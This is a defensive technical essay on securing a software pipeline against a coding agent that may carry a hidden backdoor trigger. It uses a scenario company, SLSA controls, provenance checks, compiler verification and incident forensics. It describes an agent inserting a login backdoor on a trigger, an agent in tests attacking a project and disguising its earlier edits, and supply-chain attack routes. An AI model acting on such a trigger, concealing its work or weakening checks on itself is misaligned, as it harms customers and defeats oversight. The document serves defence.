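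SLSA's *Source* sets out the track's four levels. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 requires an unbroken history and a record of who made each change, level 3 requires the server to enforce the organization's own rules, and level 4 requires two trusted persons to approve every change on a protected branch. A trusted person is by definition a human, so if the agent submits the login repair under its own account, two people have to approve it. The engineer who asked for the repair can be one of them.

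An employee who controls the agent and can also approve changes could have the agent write a backdoor and then approve it, making one person's decision look like two people's. To prevent this, SLSA recommends either barring automated accounts from contributing and reviewing or requiring more human reviews when they do.

Under the standard, an organization may also let a "trusted robot" merge changes without two reviewers, an exception that resembles Ostrel's decision in June. The standard's examples are a tool that moves code between repositories and Dependabot, which proposes library updates. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and codebase that no one person can influence alone. The definition doesn't mention input such as commit messages, so a company could argue that a coding agent qualifies because nobody at the company can alter its program alone. Ostrel should not grant its agent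 this exception, because anyone who can write a commit message can influence what the agent does next.

An approval also has to apply to the final version of the change, so it should lapse if the agent edits its work after a reviewer has approved it. This is a realistic concern. AISI reports that, during its tests, the agent that attacked an open-source project edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged its pull request.

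Two-person approval removes the agent's authority to merge alone, which breaks A, but the attack can still succeed if both reviewers miss the backdoor. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, an older draft, excludes from the standard's scope both reviewers who are deceived by a harmless-looking change and reviewers who approve without reading. At ten changes a day and ten minutes per reviewer, Ostrel would spend 200 minutes a day on reviews. A company of sixty can spare that time, but reviewers may stop reading carefully after months of daily reviews.

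### Files the agent should not change

Since July, Ostrel's agent has been able to edit build settings, so it can weaken some of the checks on its own work. The server should reject any change the agent makes to existing tests, build settings or its own instruction files unless a person responsible for those files approves it.

Attackers have already used files of this kind in Miasma's third wave, when they pushed a commit to a Microsoft repository. The commit message described a code change, but the commit changed no source code. NSFOCUS found that it added a program for stealing credentials and four settings files that made Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and the editor VS Code run it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI would run the program at the start of a session, and VS Code would run it when a developer opened the folder. The commit message also included a standard marker for skipping the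 pipeline's automatic checks. A company can make this marker harmless by requiring every check to pass before a merge, so that a skipped check blocks the change.

Protecting these files only on the main branch isn't enough, because build systems often run the workflow file from a newly pushed branch before anyone reviews it. An agent that can push a branch with an altered workflow may therefore be able to run commands on the build system without merging anything. Ostrel can reduce this risk by keeping release credentials out of build and test jobs and letting only jobs from the protected branch request those credentials.

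These limits break A for the pipeline and keep the later checks working, which helps against U. They don't stop the September backdoor, because the agent puts it in ordinary login code, which it has to be able to edit.

### A separate identity for the agent

If the agent works under an engineer's account, its commits look like the engineer's. A separate account and signing key let the server apply stricter rules to the agent, and let investigators list everything it has submitted.

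The author's name on a commit doesn't reliably identify who made it. Miasma, for example, used the name of GitHub's own automation (Microsoft, 2026). Investigators at Boost Security traced the pushes to one maintainer's account using GitHub's activity records, which show the account that logged in to make each push. The records couldn't show who was using the account.

The agent must not be able to access an engineer's key either, because an agent that runs on an engineer's laptop with the engineer's full permissions could sign a commit as that person. Ostrel should run the agent on a separate machine or under a separate user account.

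A signing identity doesn't stop the attack by itself, because Ostrel's agent would sign the backdoor with its own valid key. But once somebody finds that commit, Ostrel can use the signature to identify the agent's other commits, which are also suspect.

### What provenance proves

On 22 September the pipeline builds and signs the release and attaches provenance. SLSA's provenance uses the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software. Each statement ties a file's hash to a claim, such as which repository, commit and build steps produced the file. A project can also use in-toto to specify which steps must happen and whose key must sign each one. A verifier then checks that files pass unchanged from one step to the next. This can prove that a review took place between the commit and the build, but not that the reviewer noticed anything wrong.

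SLSA grades how hard it is to falsify provenance. Build level 1 requires provenance to exist. At level 2, a trusted part of the build platform generates and signs it, so the project's own build job can't put arbitrary content in it. Level 3 also isolates builds from one another and prevents them from accessing the signing key. If Ostrel used a level 3 platform, the agent could still alter the build steps, but it couldn't make the provenance describe steps other than the ones that ran.

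Valid provenance therefore proves which build system made a file, from which commit, and how, but not that the commit is free of malicious code. The SLSA specification explicitly excludes code quality and producers who intentionally make malicious software from its scope.

On 1 June 2026, the attackers behind Miasma published more than 90 malicious versions of 32 packages from Red Hat's cloud services. Microsoft found that these versions carried authentic provenance signatures. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how they got them. Someone using a maintainer's account pushed a counterfeit release workflow to a new branch. The workflow ran immediately and received a short-lived token for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. npm accepted the token because the organization, repository and workflow filename were correct, but it didn't check the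 branch. In the nine cases Boost Security could measure, the branch existed for between 1 and 73 seconds.

The protection on the main branch worked, but the attackers didn't need that branch because they could publish from a throwaway one. The provenance accurately recorded the throwaway branch's name in a public log, but nothing in the publishing process compared that name with the branch Red Hat releases from.

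| What a verifier should check | Miasma's packages | Ostrel's release |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the recorded hash match the file? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it the expected repository? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a release branch? | No | Yes |
| Are they the expected build steps? | Expected filename, new contents | Yes |

A customer who checked which branch Miasma's packages were built from would have rejected them. SLSA 1.0's *Threats & mitigations*, published years earlier, describes this attack, in which someone builds from an unprotected branch, and instructs verifiers to reject the result. It also recommends that two people approve any change to the list of expected values, since an attacker who could edit the list could make a bad release pass.

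Boost Security recommends tying publication to a GitHub environment, a setting that can restrict a job to protected branches. The company published its analysis while the attack was under way. It inferred the registry's settings from what the attackers managed to do. It suspects, but hasn't confirmed, that they stole the account's credentials from a developer's computer.

Microsoft also describes the worm republishing other maintainers' packages with forged provenance. Build levels 2 and 3 make such forgery harder, but the first packages had true provenance, so only comparing it with the expected branch would have exposed them.

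Ostrel's release passes every check in the table because the backdoor is in the official repository, on the protected branch, and the normal pipeline built it. Provenance still helps Ostrel by blocking ways to get malicious code to customers without committing it to the repository. An attacker who has to commit the backdoor must get it past review, tests and tools such as Lily. In the XZ Utils case, a necessary part of the backdoor was only in the release packages, so comparing them with the repository would have revealed it.

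### Rebuilding the release and the compiler

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Ostrel could rebuild the 22 September release on a second machine that the agent can't reach, then compare the two results. A difference could have a harmless cause, such as a recorded time, or it could come from tampering during the build. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the company's build platform and added malicious behavior during each build. To pass this comparison, an attacker would have to compromise both machines in the same way.

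Both machines could still use the same altered compiler, as in Thompson's attack. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes how to test for this with a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T a compiler from another origin. Write c(s, X) for the file that results from compiling s with compiler X. The test has three steps:

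1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. This confirms that the compiler can reproduce itself, though an altered compiler like Thompson's can do so too.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again with B and compare the result with A.

If A is honest, then

c(s, B) = A

B will usually differ from A because T translates the source differently. But A and B both come from s, so they should behave identically and produce the same file when they compile s. If A contains a hidden addition that isn't in s, B won't contain it, and the comparison in step 3 will fail. T only has to be free of anything that would affect this result.

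A match shows that the source accurately represents the compiler. People can then look for a backdoor by reading the source, which Thompson's attack prevented. Both methods break U for tampering that leaves no trace in the source, but Ostrel's release would pass both because its source contains the backdoor, and so does every faithful build.

There is no direct equivalent for checking a coding agent. Two models with no hidden rule for inserting backdoors will usually write different code to fix the same login error, so a difference between their code isn't evidence that either model has such a rule.

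### Staged release and network limits

npm offers a feature called staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Boost Security believes that this would have stopped Miasma's automated publishing, but maintainers have to turn it on, and it expects few to do so. At Ostrel, the person approving the release of 22 September would see that the tests had passed and the provenance was valid, and would probably approve it.

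Ostrel could also give the new version to 20 of its 400 customers two weeks before everyone else. These customers wouldn't notice a backdoor that does nothing until someone enters the secret input. The delay helps mainly by giving slower checks time to run, such as a second review of the login code or a long fuzzing run. Without it, all 400 customers would install the release before these checks finished. If the checks had an even chance of finding the backdoor within the two weeks, the delay would reduce the expected number of affected customers from 400 to 210. Staging therefore weakens U, but it doesn't protect the first 20 customers.

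Network limits can apply to the agent or to the product. After the July incident, AISI began building finer network controls into its cyber tests, and it now requires staff to justify internet access. An agent that can reach only its repository and an approved package server can't easily attack other people's projects or send data to a stranger, but it can still write a login backdoor with that access alone. The credential-stealing program that the attackers behind Miasma planted in repositories also started without network access, because it included its main code.

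Limits on the product would do more against Ostrel's attacker. If a customer accepts payroll logins only from its own network, an outsider who knows the secret input can't reach the login page, which breaks W for outsiders. However, many customers would refuse this because employees often check their pay from home.

### What each control breaks

| Control | Condition broken | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
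| Narrow, short-lived credentials | A and W | NSFOCUS: attackers misused the same account 17 days later | The agent can misuse permissions that its task requires |
| Verified plug-in versions | I, for rules in swapped plug-ins | AIR: four agents didn't check the pinned commit | Rules in the weights or in an approved version |
| Protected branch and two-person approval | A | The main branch held against Miasma | Reviewers can miss the backdoor |
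| Protected tests, build settings and instructions | A and U | NSFOCUS: attackers planted settings files | A backdoor in ordinary code |
| Separate identity for the agent | None alone, but it helps against U | Boost Security: server records identified the account | The agent can sign a backdoor |
| Provenance, with the branch checked | A, for releases from outside the protected branch | Boost Security: Miasma's provenance named a throwaway branch | A backdoor in the official source |
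| Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling | U, for tampering during the build | Wheeler: a method for comparing a compiler with its source | The same |
| Staged release | U, in part | No trial with a dormant backdoor | The first customers |
| Network limits | A for the agent, W for the product | AISI: an agent with open internet access attacked a real project | Logins from permitted networks |

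None of these controls breaks D or T, because a rule in the weights can survive all of them and the trigger message still reaches the agent. The pipeline can only limit what happens after that. For the September backdoor, two-person approval matters most, because it is the only control in the table that requires someone to look at the change before it becomes part of the product.

### Logs that connect a trigger to a change

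If every control fails, Ostrel will have to work out what happened from its records. An ordinary repository shows what the agent wrote but not what it read beforehand. SLSA's source provenance doesn't show this either, because it covers who made a change and which rules the server enforced. But the standard leaves the detailed format open, so Ostrel could attach the agent's session identifier to each commit.

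| Record | What to keep | What it would show at Ostrel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | All the text the model received, including the system prompt and tool results | The message of 14 September among the recent commits |
| Output | Commands, file edits and the hash of each resulting commit | The step at which the agent added the second way to log in |
| Loaded state | Versions of the model, harness and plug-ins, with copies of memory, skills and instruction files | Which files could have contained the rule |
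| Server events | The account behind each push, approval, merge and build | Who uploaded the trigger, or at least whose account |

Ostrel has to record the requests that the harness sends to the model, because a recording of the terminal would omit Claude Code's system prompt and the trigger message in it. Ostrel also has to copy the agent's saved files at the start of each session, because the agent may rewrite them before the session ends.

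These records should be on a system where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them. Miasma's attackers deleted their branches within about a minute, but they couldn't edit GitHub's activity records, and Boost Security recovered the branch names from there. They also couldn't edit the public log, which still held the provenance after npm had removed the packages.

Storage is cheap enough to keep logs for years. If an agent runs ten sessions a day, each with 200,000 tokens at about four bytes per token, its logs take up 8 megabytes a day, or just under 3 gigabytes a year. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would lose the September session by mid-December, and someone might not find the backdoor until the following summer. Ostrel should keep the logs at least as long as any customer uses a release the agent worked on. Few people should have access to them, because they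 will contain passwords and payroll data the agent came across.

Ostrel could also monitor the agent's actions or written reasoning live, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee in this way.

### Tracing the damage after a discovery

Suppose that at the end of November an engineer finds the second way to log in. Ostrel has to stop the agent without destroying the evidence. Clearing the agent's memory immediately might remove the rule, but then nobody could show where it had been. The company should disconnect the agent's machine, copy everything on it, and only then replace the credentials. The order can also matter because Miasma left a decoy credential on some computers, and Microsoft warns that revoking it could make the malware delete the user's files.

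The next task is to list the agent's changes. At ten a day since June, it will have merged more than 1,500 that no person reviewed. Investigators need logs of what the agent read to decide which to check first. If the agent sees the latest 20 commit messages before each task, the message of 14 September was in its context for only about 20 sessions. Investigators can start with the changes from those sessions, then check other changes that affect logins, permissions or payments. They can't stop after the first 20 sessions, because the agent may have responded to an earlier trigger that nobody has found.

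Provenance records the commit behind each release, which helps Ostrel list every release whose history includes the backdoor and every customer who installed one of them.

Investigators then have to find the rule. Matsuoka represents the agent's behavior as a probability:

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h)

Here a is the action, θ the model's weights, x the current input, e the environment, m the memory or configuration and h the harness. To find where the rule is stored, investigators can replay the login repair in an isolated copy of the repository, keeping the request and commit history the same each time. Between runs, they replace the weights, the saved files and the harness with clean versions, separately and in combination.

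| What remains of the original agent | Conclusion if the backdoor appears |
|---|---|
| Only the weights | The weights contain the rule |
| Only the saved files | The memory, skills or instructions contain it |
| Only the harness | The harness or a plug-in contains it |
| Two or three parts, but no part alone | The rule needs more than one part to work |

The memory file may still be the source of the rule even if the clean model produces no backdoor when it reads the file. The original model may follow a hostile instruction in the file that the clean model refuses.

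Three parts with two versions each make 2³ = 8 combinations. Testing for a rule that works once in ten attempts takes 29 replays of each combination, or 232 in all. For a rule that works once in 50, it takes 149 of each, or 1,192 in all. The developer of a rented model may also have withdrawn the September version by November, which would make the replays impossible. Ostrel should ask the developer to preserve that version as soon as it suspects a rule.

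Replacing only the part that looks compromised is risky. Matsuoka points out that a new model doesn't remove a malicious skill, and that an ordinary rollback can bring back the dormant rule. At Ostrel, a backup from August would restore whatever the agent's memory file contained then. In the Miasma incident, npm removed the malicious packages, but the attackers had also altered branches, and a developer who opened one of those in a coding agent could still run the malware.

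Ostrel should therefore rebuild each part from the latest record that the agent couldn't have influenced:

- **Agent:** a model from a verified source, which must be a different model if the weights contained the rule, with a fresh harness and an empty memory. People can add back notes whose origin they know.
- **Tests and build settings:** the last versions that people approved before the agent could change them. For tests that means before June, and for build settings before July.
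- **Build system:** a clean machine, with a new signing key if the agent could have reached the old one.
- **Source code:** the current version without the backdoor, after people have reviewed the agent's other unreviewed changes. Discarding five months of work would be safer, but few companies could afford it.

If Ostrel then adopts two-person approval, it can claim that protection only for later changes. Under SLSA's rules, a control counts from the first change it covers. If the control lapses, the count starts over when it resumes.

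The new release closes the backdoor, but it doesn't undo what an intruder may already have done with it. Someone who got in during October could have copied payroll records or created an ordinary account to use later. Ostrel has to tell each affected customer when they installed the first bad release, so they can check every login and new account since then.
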